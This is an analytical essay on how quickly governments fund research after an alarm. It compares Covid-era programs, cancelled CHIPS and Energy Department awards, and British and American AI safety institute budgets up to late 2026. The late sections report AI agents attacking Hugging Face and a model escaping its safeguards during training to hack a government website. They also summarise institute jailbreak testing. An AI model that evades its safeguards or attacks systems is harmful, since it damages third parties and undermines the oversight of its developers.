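Warp Speed's officials could describe what they wanted to buy, which was hundreds of millions of doses of a safe vaccine that protected people against Covid-19. Officials could not have written a purchase contract for a long Covid treatment, because nobody knew whether the answer would be an antiviral, a drug that calms the immune system or several treatments for different groups of patients.

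Several companies already knew how to develop and make vaccines, or could hire firms that did. RECOVER had to recruit its study sites, agree on methods and build its databases. Health Rising reported that Walter Koroshetz, one of the NIH institute directors in charge, called starting up "a big lift".

Vaccine trials had a simple test of success. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people in the placebo group caught Covid-19, compared with 8 in the vaccine group, which was about the same size. That is 95% fewer cases, which gives an efficacy of 95%. Researchers designing a long Covid trial have to decide which symptoms to measure, how to measure them and how much improvement is enough, and they reasonably disagree about all three.

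Warp Speed and RECOVER also differed in how they were managed. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, led Warp Speed's scientific side, and General Gustave Perna ran its operations, so everyone would have known whom to blame if the program had failed. Slaoui and Perna could also call on other agencies. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, the State Department sped up visas for technicians, and officials used emergency powers to give vaccine suppliers priority for scarce materials. RECOVER's *Leadership Q&A* shows that the directors of three NIH institutes shared its leadership. New York University coordinated the main observational studies, and Duke University ran the trials. Outsiders found it hard to tell who had decided to put off the trials.

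The two programs differed in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. A British trial called RECOVERY, which was unrelated to NIH's similarly named program, offers some evidence. In March 2020, its researchers began testing several existing drugs at once on people in the hospital with Covid-19 and counting how many died within 28 days. By June they had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The research was open-ended in that nobody knew which drug would help, but it had a clear test of success and central leadership. This suggests that a clear test may matter more for speed than knowing in advance which product to buy.

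The difficulty of the science also matters. Most people recover from Covid-19 without treatment, which was a good sign that a vaccine could train the immune system to fight the virus. HIV is a much harder target because it mutates quickly and the immune system almost never clears it. Researchers still don't have an HIV vaccine, though they have been working on one since the 1980s with large public budgets, experienced companies and a test of success as simple as Pfizer's.

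## Money proposed but never voted, and money voted but withdrawn

NIH had $1.15 billion for long Covid, though patients complained about how slowly it used the money. The White House had a much larger plan to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress never funded most of it.

Programs that Congress paid for are poor evidence of how often an alarm leads to funding. Suppose that over several decades 20 alarms lead to serious calls for research funding. Legislatures vote large sums after 5 of them, and a later government cancels one of the 5 programs. Someone who studies only the 5 laws will find that every alarm led to funding. The true rate is 25%, or 20% if we exclude the cancelled program. Studying only the 5 laws also overstates the expected amount. If each law provided $4 billion, the average across all 20 alarms is $1 billion.

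Nobody has a complete list of alarms, because those that lead to nothing leave few records. Failed proposals are easier to find, and including them partly corrects the bias toward alarms that had an effect. However, the best-documented proposals come from presidents and Senate leaders, who are more likely than most to get money.

### The pandemic preparedness plan of 2021

President Biden proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in spring 2021. By summer, Democrats in Congress were considering cutting this to as little as $5 billion to make room for priorities such as paid leave and prekindergarten, according to The Hill's *Democrats consider scaling back new funds to fight next pandemic*.

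On September 3, 2021, the White House published *American Pandemic Preparedness*, a plan with an estimated cost of $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years, on top of existing budgets. The total included $24.2 billion for vaccines, $11.8 billion for treatments, and $2 billion for preventing laboratory accidents and biological attacks. One goal was to have a vaccine designed, tested and reviewed within 100 days of recognizing a new threat, compared with 314 days for the first Covid-19 vaccines.

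The White House estimated that Covid-19 had cost the United States $16 trillion. A pandemic like that every 20 years would cost an average of $800 billion a year. The plan would cost between $6.5 billion and $9.3 billion a year, so on those figures it would pay for itself if it prevented little more than 1% of the damage.

Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, told reporters that the administration wanted at least $15 billion from the Build Back Better Act, a budget bill then before Congress, and would seek the rest in later appropriations. He was "very optimistic" about the $15 billion (*On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, White House transcript, 2021). The bill contained $15.8 billion for preparedness when House Democrats introduced it later that month, but by November that had fallen to $3 billion.

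KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) reports a cut of 63%, but this includes broader public health spending, such as training for doctors and nurses. Preparedness alone fell by 81%, while the whole bill shrank by half, from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. Democrats protected preparedness less than most of their other priorities. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security worried that without funding the plan would be "a smart unfunded mandate", according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*.

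The House passed the bill in November 2021 by 220 votes to 213. In December Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, said he would oppose it, and the Senate never passed it. The smaller climate and health law that Congress passed in August 2022 contained no money for the pandemic plan.

Meanwhile, in March 2022, the administration had requested even more, $88.2 billion over five years. This would have been mandatory funding, which a law provides outside the annual appropriations bills. The White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022) proposes $40 billion of this for ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, $28 billion for CDC, and $12.1 billion for NIH.

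| Date | Step | Preparedness money ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | President's first proposal | 30 |
| September 2021 | White House plan, over 7 to 10 years | 65.3 |
| September 2021 | House bill as introduced | 15.8 |
| November 2021 | House bill as revised | 3.0 |
| March 2022 | Mandatory request, over five years | 88.2 |
| March 2023 | Mandatory request | 20 |
| March 2024 | Mandatory request, over five years | 20 |

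Congress provided none of the mandatory money. The line for it in the budget table of ASPR's *FY 2025 President's Request* is blank for fiscal years 2023 and 2024. By then the administration had cut its request for the health agencies from $81.7 billion to $20 billion.

### What Congress enacted instead

Congress passed a preparedness law on December 29, 2022, in its annual spending package. The Congressional Research Service's *PREVENT Pandemics Act* (2023) calls it the first broad set of reforms to pandemic policy since Covid-19 began. The law created a White House office to coordinate preparedness and strengthened the collection of public health data. It provided no major new funding, and Congress left out $10 billion that Biden had requested to keep fighting Covid-19. Republicans argued that earlier pandemic laws had already provided billions, according to Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep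 effort receives mixed reviews* (2022). Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, welcomed the law but feared that people would think Congress had "checked that box".

Some money came through the ordinary budget. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Making Health Care More Affordable* lists a $760 million increase for CDC in fiscal year 2023, including $150 million more for local and national public health capacity, $75 million for better data and $20 million for emergency preparedness grants. ASPR's budget that year was $3.6 billion. Even with the increases at other agencies, the new money was far below the yearly sums in the 2021 plan.

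Later budgets added little. In March 2024 congressional leaders agreed on another $65 million for BARDA, the agency that had financed much of Warp Speed, and $15 million for the national stockpile, but the same package took back $4.3 billion of unspent Covid-19 money, Axios (2024) reported. CDC's core budget for fiscal year 2026 was $9.227 billion, about the same as in 2023 before adjusting for inflation. For 2027 the Trump administration proposed $5.485 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), although part of the drop would come from moving programs to other agencies.

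Covid-19 therefore supports two opposite conclusions about whether funding follows an alarm. Congress provided emergency money quickly, and Operation Warp Speed used it to buy vaccines. The proposal to prevent another pandemic came when vaccines were already available, and Congress let it fail. A forecaster who considers only the vaccines is counting money spent on a disease that was already killing people. Most AI safety research looks more like the prevention proposal, since it aims to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet.

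### The Senate's $32 billion for AI

On May 15, 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, four senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI policy. They wanted Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on "(non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible, and asked the appropriations committee to draft emergency legislation to close the gap between current spending and that target. Schumer said defense spending on AI would probably be about the same amount.

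In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress, estimated that civilian agencies had spent about $1 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2020. It recommended doubling that amount every year for five years, which would bring it to $32 billion a year. NIH, which had far more laboratories and reviewers, had taken five years to double its budget once.

Actual spending reached about $3 billion in fiscal year 2023, of which $1.8 billion had AI as its "core" subject, according to *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024). Ambrose wrote that the government had not come close to the commission's pace. That seems a little harsh for the $3 billion figure, because if spending was to reach $32 billion in 2026, the target year that The Hill gave, the schedule required only $4 billion in 2023. To meet that target, however, spending would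 have had to grow more than tenfold in the next three years.

Congress passed no emergency AI appropriation before its term ended in January 2025. The spending limits it had agreed to in 2023 made large increases through the regular appropriations bills very difficult, and Schumer's party lost control of the Senate in the November 2024 election. Congress then passed a year-long continuing resolution that kept most agencies close to their 2024 budgets for fiscal year 2025.

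Only part of the proposed $32 billion was for AI safety. The roadmap asked for money for AI testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and for the new US AI Safety Institute, but it did not name a sum for either. The same list included semiconductor research, help with running elections, repairs to NIST's buildings and new computer systems for federal agencies. The senators mentioned the risk of "doomsday scenarios" in their introduction, but their main arguments for the money were scientific progress and American leadership. A forecaster would have to estimate the safety share separately, and such estimates have varied widely for nanotechnology.

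The roadmap also asked Congress to pay for parts of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 that it had authorized but not fully funded. The law's semiconductor research had a much better start, because Congress appropriated the money immediately.

### The chip research money and Natcast

The CHIPS Act gave the Commerce Department $50 billion, with $39 billion for building factories and $11 billion for research and development. The National Semiconductor Technology Center, a partnership in which companies, universities and the government would develop new chips, was the largest of several programs sharing the $11 billion. The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick announces $7.4 billion in cuts to Biden-era CHIPS funding dispenser* incorrectly said the whole $11 billion was for the center.

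A nonprofit called Natcast, which Commerce officials had helped set up in 2023, was to run the center. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, NIST awarded Natcast up to $6.3 billion under a long-term agreement, according to its announcement, *Department of Commerce Finalizes Long-Term Partnership with Natcast*. The Commerce Department added $1.1 billion for Natcast to operate a facility for advanced packaging, which joins chips together. The two awards totaled $7.4 billion, or 67% of all the research money.

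If the full value of the awards counts as obligated, Commerce had obligated more than half of the money 29 months after the law passed. Seven months later, on August 25, 2025, Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, announced that his department would not honor the agreement and that NIST would run the center itself. That decision left little of the money obligated.

Lutnick gave a legal reason and a political one. Federal law bars agencies from setting up corporations without permission from Congress, and the Commerce Department concluded that its former officials had set up Natcast illegally. On that view, the agreement was invalid from the start, regardless of how Natcast performed. Lutnick also called Natcast a "slush fund" that had enriched Biden's supporters, and his department complained that it was staffed with former Biden officials, according to The Star's *US Commerce voids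 Biden's $7.4 billion semiconductor research grant deal* (2025).

Natcast did not respond to requests for comment from Manufacturing Dive. Its defenders could point out that Congress had told Commerce to create the center as a partnership with private companies, which an outside organization could reasonably run. That doesn't settle whether officials could legally found Natcast themselves. Lutnick's two charges are also separate, since officials could have created Natcast unlawfully and still have intended it to do useful research.

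The Commerce Department kept the money for semiconductors but changed what it would fund. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reported that by November 2025 Natcast had closed and Commerce was taking a "venture-capital approach" to the funds. In later research awards to companies, Commerce required a minority stake in return, and NIST continued to invite proposals.

The factory program did better, with Commerce awarding money to nine more projects in the year after July 2025, for a total of 49 at 24 companies. But in August 2026, four years after the law passed, GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) found that the department still needed a plan for meeting the law's research requirements. Chip researchers had lost time and whatever Natcast's staff had prepared, though taxpayers had not lost the $7.4 billion.

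### The Energy Department's canceled awards

DOE canceled awards on a larger scale. On May 30, 2025, it ended 24 awards worth more than $3.7 billion, several of them for carbon capture. On October 2, it announced it was ending another 321 awards, which supported 223 projects, and put the savings at $7.56 billion. Most of this money came from the infrastructure law of 2021 and other Biden-era programs.

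DOE said the projects did not meet the country's energy needs, were not economically viable and would not earn a good return for taxpayers. It also complained that the awards had been rushed. Of the 24 awards canceled in May, the previous administration had signed 16 between the November 2024 election and the inauguration.

There is a reasonable case for canceling weak projects, since DOE lost money after the 2009 stimulus by staying too long in several failing carbon capture projects. But a review of each project's merits would not easily explain which projects were canceled in October. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced the cancellations on the first day of a government shutdown and listed 16 states where the projects were located, all of which had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024.

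The city of Saint Paul, Minnesota, and several nonprofit groups sued, arguing that DOE had punished them for how their states voted. The government did not deny that the vote had influenced its choice of awards. In January 2026 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

The ruling covered seven awards worth about $27.5 million, less than half a percent of the October total. It gave other recipients a precedent to cite, but each still had to appeal to DOE or sue. A company that needs the money to pay contractors may have to abandon its project long before a court decides whether the cancellation was legal.

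### How a government can withdraw money

Officials used different legal powers in these cases, and the choice affects whether researchers might still see the money.

| Means | Who acts | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Ending an award | Agency | Becomes available for other awards, if its deadline has not passed |
| Rescission | Congress | Returns to the treasury |
| Impoundment | President or agency | Remains unspent while the dispute continues |
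| Lapse | Nobody has to act | Can no longer fund new awards |

Most federal grants contain a termination clause. The standard government-wide rule lets an agency end an award that no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities", as far as the law allows. Recipients argue that "agency priorities" cannot mean whatever a new administration prefers, because a grant would then be barely binding. Agencies reply that voters are entitled to a change of priorities, and that recipients accepted the clause when they signed.

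For recipients of canceled grants, the choice of court can matter as much as the legal argument. In two emergency rulings in 2025, one of them about NIH grants, the Supreme Court indicated that recipients who want the money should usually go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally can't order an agency to restart a program. A laboratory might win years later, after its staff have found other jobs. Saint Paul and the other plaintiffs avoided this route by winning on a constitutional claim.

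Impoundment means refusing to spend money that Congress has appropriated. A 1974 law forbids the president to do this merely because he disagrees with the purpose, and allows only temporary delays, such as the freeze during a rescission request. Vought and other officials consider the law unconstitutional. They argue that an appropriation is a maximum, which the president doesn't have to spend in full. GAO rejects this argument, and in August 2025 it concluded that NIH had broken the law by withholding research money. GAO can report violations to Congress and can sue, but it can't release the money.

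Private groups may not be able to enforce the 1974 law. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion of foreign aid, most of that year's pocket rescission, while a lawsuit continued. The Court reasoned that the plaintiffs probably had no right to sue under that law.

An agency that ends one award and pays for similar work elsewhere is not impounding funds. Commerce could redirect Natcast's money this way because Congress had made the CHIPS funds available until spent. Such no-year money does not expire, but it gives a new administration more freedom to change the program.

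### Which money is most at risk

Late awards seem especially vulnerable. The Biden administration signed the Natcast agreement in its final week, and two-thirds of the awards that DOE canceled in May 2025 dated from after the election. This may be partly because officials hurried to protect money they expected a new administration to cancel, so the lateness did not necessarily cause the cancellations. Even so, an agency that takes two and a half years to make its main award may be leaving the decision to the next president.

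Giving most of the money to a single organization also allowed Lutnick to undo two-thirds of the CHIPS research budget at once. But spreading it widely would not have been enough to protect it, since DOE canceled 321 awards in one announcement. Commerce kept expanding the CHIPS factory program, which had support from both parties and companies with plants under construction. Research programs rarely have anything as visible to show after three years.

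Cancellations also weaken the case for measuring speed by obligations. In the hypothetical $100 million program described earlier, a new administration that canceled every grant at the end of the second year could withhold up to $60 million of the $90 million counted as committed.

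## Government money for AI safety since 2023

The first two government institutes for AI safety both outlasted the governments that founded them, though neither still has the word "safety" in its name. The British institute has a budget of tens of millions of pounds a year, and ministers promised it more in October 2026. The American institute has had about $10 million a year since fiscal year 2024. In December 2026 Congress was considering several larger amounts but had not yet settled on one.

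### The £100 million taskforce

On April 24, 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI systems, like the one behind ChatGPT, that people can adapt to many tasks. The announcement came less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, which may have prompted it.

Whether this was safety money at the time is debatable. Ministers wanted the taskforce to build Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage the technology's use, as well as make it safe. Under its chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, it turned into a safety research group over the summer of 2023, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. Unlike the agencies that had counted other nanotechnology research as safety research, the government here announced a mixed program, most of which later became safety research.

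When it launched the Institute, the government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the Institute could show that it still needed the money. Labour kept the Institute after winning the July 2024 election, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name suited the Institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Studying fraud and child sexual abuse is quite different from studying how to keep a powerful AI system under control.

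| Date | Commitment to the taskforce or Institute | Period |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100m | "Initial" funding |
| 2025 | £66m, the Institute's own figure for its budget | One year |
| June 2025 | £240m | Spending review, three or four years |
| October 2026 | £120m more | Not given |

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the £240 million as part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. The 2025 spending review set departments' day-to-day budgets for three years from April 2026 and their investment budgets for four. Whether the £240 million is an increase depends on which period it covers, a point missing from headlines about it. Over three years it comes to £80 million a year, about a fifth more than before, but over four it comes to £60 million a year, which would be a cut. Three years seems more likely, because an institute like this spends most of its money on staff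 time.

All these announced figures are budgets, so they don't show when the Institute had committed half of the first £100 million. The Institute has been a directorate of a government department, and its payments fall within the department's accounts. Computer Weekly reported that ministers said in July 2026 they were moving it to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The move will make its spending harder to follow from one year to the next.

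The Institute's staff numbers give a rough indication of its spending. Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June 2023, the department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. The Institute had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Thirty people at £200,000 each, including overheads, would cost £6 million a year. Salaries can therefore have used only a small part of the £100 million in the first year, and the rest must have gone to computing and outside contracts or remained unspent.

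### The Alignment Project

The Institute also pays for research elsewhere. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000, enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant.

The Alignment Project is larger. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody can check every action. The Institute opened the call on July 30, 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and applicants had until September 10 to submit a first outline. In February 2026, it announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries. The fund had grown to £27 million by then, and the Institute planned a second round for the summer.

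That is quick for a new competition. NIH took longer to announce its regional biodefense centers, although those awards were much bigger. But the £27 million isn't all British public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, charitable funders and the Canadian government's own institute. The £27 million is also the total for the fund, so it doesn't measure the value of the first 60 grants or how much money the researchers have received. A university that won a two-year grant in February 2026 would have drawn less than half of it by December if it spent the money evenly.

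### The British package of October 2026

On October 24, 2026, four days before his first Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, announced an AI package. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for the Institute and £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of the £165 million, £100 million is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million is for disease surveillance and medicines against priority pathogens.

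The Budget on October 28 confirmed both amounts. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that it also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. AI agents are systems that take actions by themselves, such as running programs or using websites. The unit will try to detect agents operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. Koopman puts the whole package at more than £700 million, up from the roughly £600 million ministers had described before the Budget.

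How much of this money is for AI safety depends on what one counts as AI safety. The table's £154 million for cyber defense comes from Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) and matches the sum of three items that Koopman lists separately.

| What is counted | Public money (£m) | Rough share of £700m |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | 17% |
| Plus the National Agentic Security Unit | 160 | 23% |
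| Plus the biosecurity initiative | 325 | 46% |
| Plus cyber defense | 479 | 68% |

The rest is for other purposes, such as investing in British AI companies, training chip designers and helping local councils adopt AI. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade association techUK, lists "£415m+" for AI security, but that figure leaves out the agentic unit and some of the cyber money.

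The second row is probably the fairest count of AI safety research and the work closest to it. The Biosecurity Lab will begin by using AI to spot new biological threats early and develop vaccines and treatments faster, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). This resembles the drugs and vaccines of Project BioShield more than it resembles research on AI systems, though it may well be valuable and could limit the harm if someone used AI to design a germ. Similarly, the planned £70 million vulnerability center will use AI to find weak points in the country's infrastructure, which would help against human hackers too.

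The government described the lab as having up to £300 million in support. Two-thirds of that comes from companies. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is not cash. Credits can pay for running a company's own models, but not for biologists or laboratory equipment. They also presumably cost the company less than their face value, because a price normally includes some profit. Earlier in October, the chip maker Nvidia had pledged $250 million of computing power to British AI safety research.

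Credits also give the recipient a reason to stay on good terms with the donor. This would matter more for the Institute, which tests the same companies' models, than for a lab studying disease.

Ministers did not say over how many years the £120 million or the £100 million would be spent, though they did for some smaller items, including £23 million over three years for research on AI's economic effects. Stan noted that the lab also had no named director, site or start date. If the Institute already had £80 million a year, £120 million over two years would raise its annual budget by 75%, and over four years by 38%. Parliament still has to approve the money, and any of it meant for the current fiscal year would normally be in the Supplementary Estimates, which usually come in February.

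### The American institute's $10 million

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, during the British summit where the UK launched its counterpart. The US institute became part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Congress first provided for it on March 9, 2024, by letting NIST spend up to $10 million of its appropriation on the institute. That was a little over 15 months after ChatGPT's release, about three times as long as the British announcement had taken.

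President Biden asked for about $50 million for the institute for fiscal year 2025. Congress passed a year-long continuing resolution instead, and the institute's funding stayed at $10 million. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said the new name reflected a turn toward innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought many of the center's functions had not changed.

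Congress again allowed up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. The British institute would have roughly ten times as much at £80 million a year, although Britain's economy is much smaller.

The administration now wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in the president's request for fiscal year 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026). The starting figure is slightly above the $10 million ceiling, perhaps because NIST counts some related work. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI would grow inside an agency that was losing staff and projects, which could make hiring easier or make colleagues at NIST resent it.

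The CAISI request is small compared with the government's other plans for AI. The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that President Trump ordered in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI, costs about $5 billion. That is nearly 180 times the request, though the $5 billion may cover several years.

### The 2027 bills

Congress has not approved the $100 million a year for CAISI that has been in the news since June 2026. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the figure came from a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who published it to get comments before introducing a bill. Later in June, the House science committee considered a separate, narrower bill by Obernolte, H.R. 9363, which proposed $20 million a year.

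Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. The committee chairman also wanted more money but was wary of harming the bill's chances. The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25.

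| Proposal for CAISI | Amount a year ($m) | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026 | Up to 10 | Appropriation, in law |
| H.R. 9363 | 20, for 2027–2032 | Authorization, approved by a House committee |
| President's request for 2027 | 28 | Request for an appropriation |
| Great American AI Act | 100, for 2027–2029 | Authorization, in a discussion draft |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | 100 | Authorization, withdrawn |

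Only the first row is actual funding. The president has requested more for 2027 than the committee's bill would authorize. By June 2026 the House had marked up its version of NIST's budget, which gave the laboratories slightly less than the president had requested. Congress had not finished the 2027 spending bills at the start of December 2026, and under the stopgap CAISI would normally continue at about its 2026 level.

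The sponsors of the authorizing bills also have little time, because any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, after winning the November elections by large margins (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, had said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help write bills. These are reasons to expect a larger authorization in 2027, but the Senate's $32 billion AI roadmap of 2024 also had senior supporters in both parties, and it produced no emergency appropriation.

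### After the July incidents

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools for developers. Other incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public over the following months. In one that came to light in September, an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

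The British package came 95 days after the July disclosure, and the Budget came 99 days after. By early December, more than four months after the disclosure, the US Congress had not appropriated any money in response. Congress took 66 days to pass its first Covid-19 funding and less than four months to pass its first emergency law after the anthrax letters.

This comparison assumes that the events of July were the trigger, which is doubtful. Obernolte and Trahan proposed their $100 million about seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and the administration had already made its $28 million request. At a hearing the day after the disclosure, Obernolte cited the attack as a sign of "the urgency of CAISI's mission", but he had already proposed the same figure. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, however, seemed to change his emphasis. In January he said CAISI should concentrate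 on standards, which NIST was good at. In July he agreed that it could use more resources and talked about recruiting people to test models. An executive order in early June, asking companies for early access to their models, may explain that shift better than the hacking.

In Britain the timing fits a little better. Healey's agentic unit is meant for the kind of incident that OpenAI had reported, and there is no obvious earlier plan for it. But governments normally settle a Budget over several months, and techUK had asked for more money for the Institute in its own submission. The most dramatic event came on October 22, when governments and companies took websites offline because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on. Healey announced the money two days later, which was too little time for officials to have designed the package in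 response, though the alarm may have helped him defend the spending.

### Researchers, pay and computing

Few people work on AI safety. Stephen McAleese counted staff at the relevant organizations in 2025 and estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other nontechnical work. Such counts are rough because many researchers at AI companies work partly on safety and partly on making products more reliable. NIH, by contrast, received more than 20,000 applications for its standard grants in 1998, before its budget doubled.

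If the Institute receives its extra £120 million over three years and spends it all on staff, at £250,000 each a year including overheads, it could employ 160 more researchers. That is more than a quarter of the number working in the technical field in 2025. It could not hire that many experienced people without taking most of them from other safety groups. Some would have to come from neighboring fields that have far more people, such as computer security and machine learning, and they would need time to learn the subject.

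The Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year. AI companies in the United States have advertised research posts with base salaries above $300,000, and shares can add much more. Ordinary US civil service salaries stop just short of $200,000. Kratsios told the House committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed bringing them in for "tours of duty" of a few years each. This works for people who will accept lower pay for the experience, but testers may then expect to work later for the companies they test.

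Congress could add its own limit through H.R. 9363, which would cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it too, saying the right number was not yet clear. If CAISI received a larger appropriation with the cap still in place, it might have to spend more of the money on contractors.

Computing power is easier to buy than staff are to hire, but it can be expensive. Suppose a test for dangerous hacking skills has 100 tasks, testers run each one 10 times because results vary, and each run costs $20. One round of testing costs $20,000. Testing five versions of a model, with and without safeguards, costs $200,000, and longer tasks cost more per run. Company credits are a real help with this kind of testing. They are less useful for research that involves training models or studying their internals, which often requires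 access to the models' parameters or to the researchers' own chips. Roll Call reported Obernolte's related concern that advanced AI research might end up happening only inside large companies. The science committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make permanent a national pool of computing power for academic researchers.

The best evidence on how many applications are worth funding comes from the Alignment Project. Its first call apparently drew more than 800 applications, of which the Institute funded about one in thirteen. NIH funded an even smaller share of applications for its 2009 Challenge Grants, about 4%. A low rate shows that many people want the money, but not how many good proposals the Institute turned away. The field is new enough that many applicants may have been trying alignment research for the first time. A government that committed £40 million a year in grants averaging £300,000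 would need to make about 133 awards a year, more than twice as many as in the first round. With the same number of applications, it would have to fund one in six, which is not unusual for a science funder. At several hundred million pounds a year, it would need to make more awards than it had applications.

### Canada and the European Union

In April 2024 Canada announced C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute. Most of the rest was for computing power. Safety's share was about 2%, close to its recent share of American nanotechnology funding. The institute opened that November and later joined the Alignment Project as a funder.

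The European Union's AI Office, set up in 2024, enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers and evaluate their models, whereas the British and American institutes have depended mainly on companies' cooperation. In 2025 the Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The sum is small, but the Office both commissions the work and has legal powers to act on it, an arrangement that American reactor regulators lacked in the 1960s.

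### What the institutes produced

The British and American institutes have delivered the tests of advanced AI models that they promised. In late 2024, about a year after both were founded, they published joint evaluations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The British institute also released Inspect, free software for running such tests, which outside researchers and some AI companies have adopted.

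Its testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found jailbreaks that worked across many harmful requests in every system it had tested. But the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A comparison of two models can't establish a trend for the whole industry.

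Companies have used some of the findings. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which together could let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The British institute had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. Anthropic also said it had changed its safeguards after the two institutes found ways around them. These accounts come from the companies, which have an interest in appearing responsive, but the fixes are specific enough to be credible.

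It is harder to find a case where a government test clearly led a company to delay or cancel a release. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee said it was concerned that the Institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, argued that year that testing could not make AI safe unless a regulator had the power to act on the results. Access has improved since then, but the objection about regulatory power still applies in Britain and the United States. Several of the 2026 incidents also happened during companies' own training and testing, before the stage at which a government's pre-release check would help most.

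Like the Atomic Energy Commission, CAISI has a conflict between promoting a technology and checking its safety. The 2027 request assigns it both to test American AI for dangers and to promote its adoption around the world. In the autumn of 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A gap that large is unlikely to be an artifact of the test, but an agency assigned to promote American AI is not an ideal judge when the results are closer.

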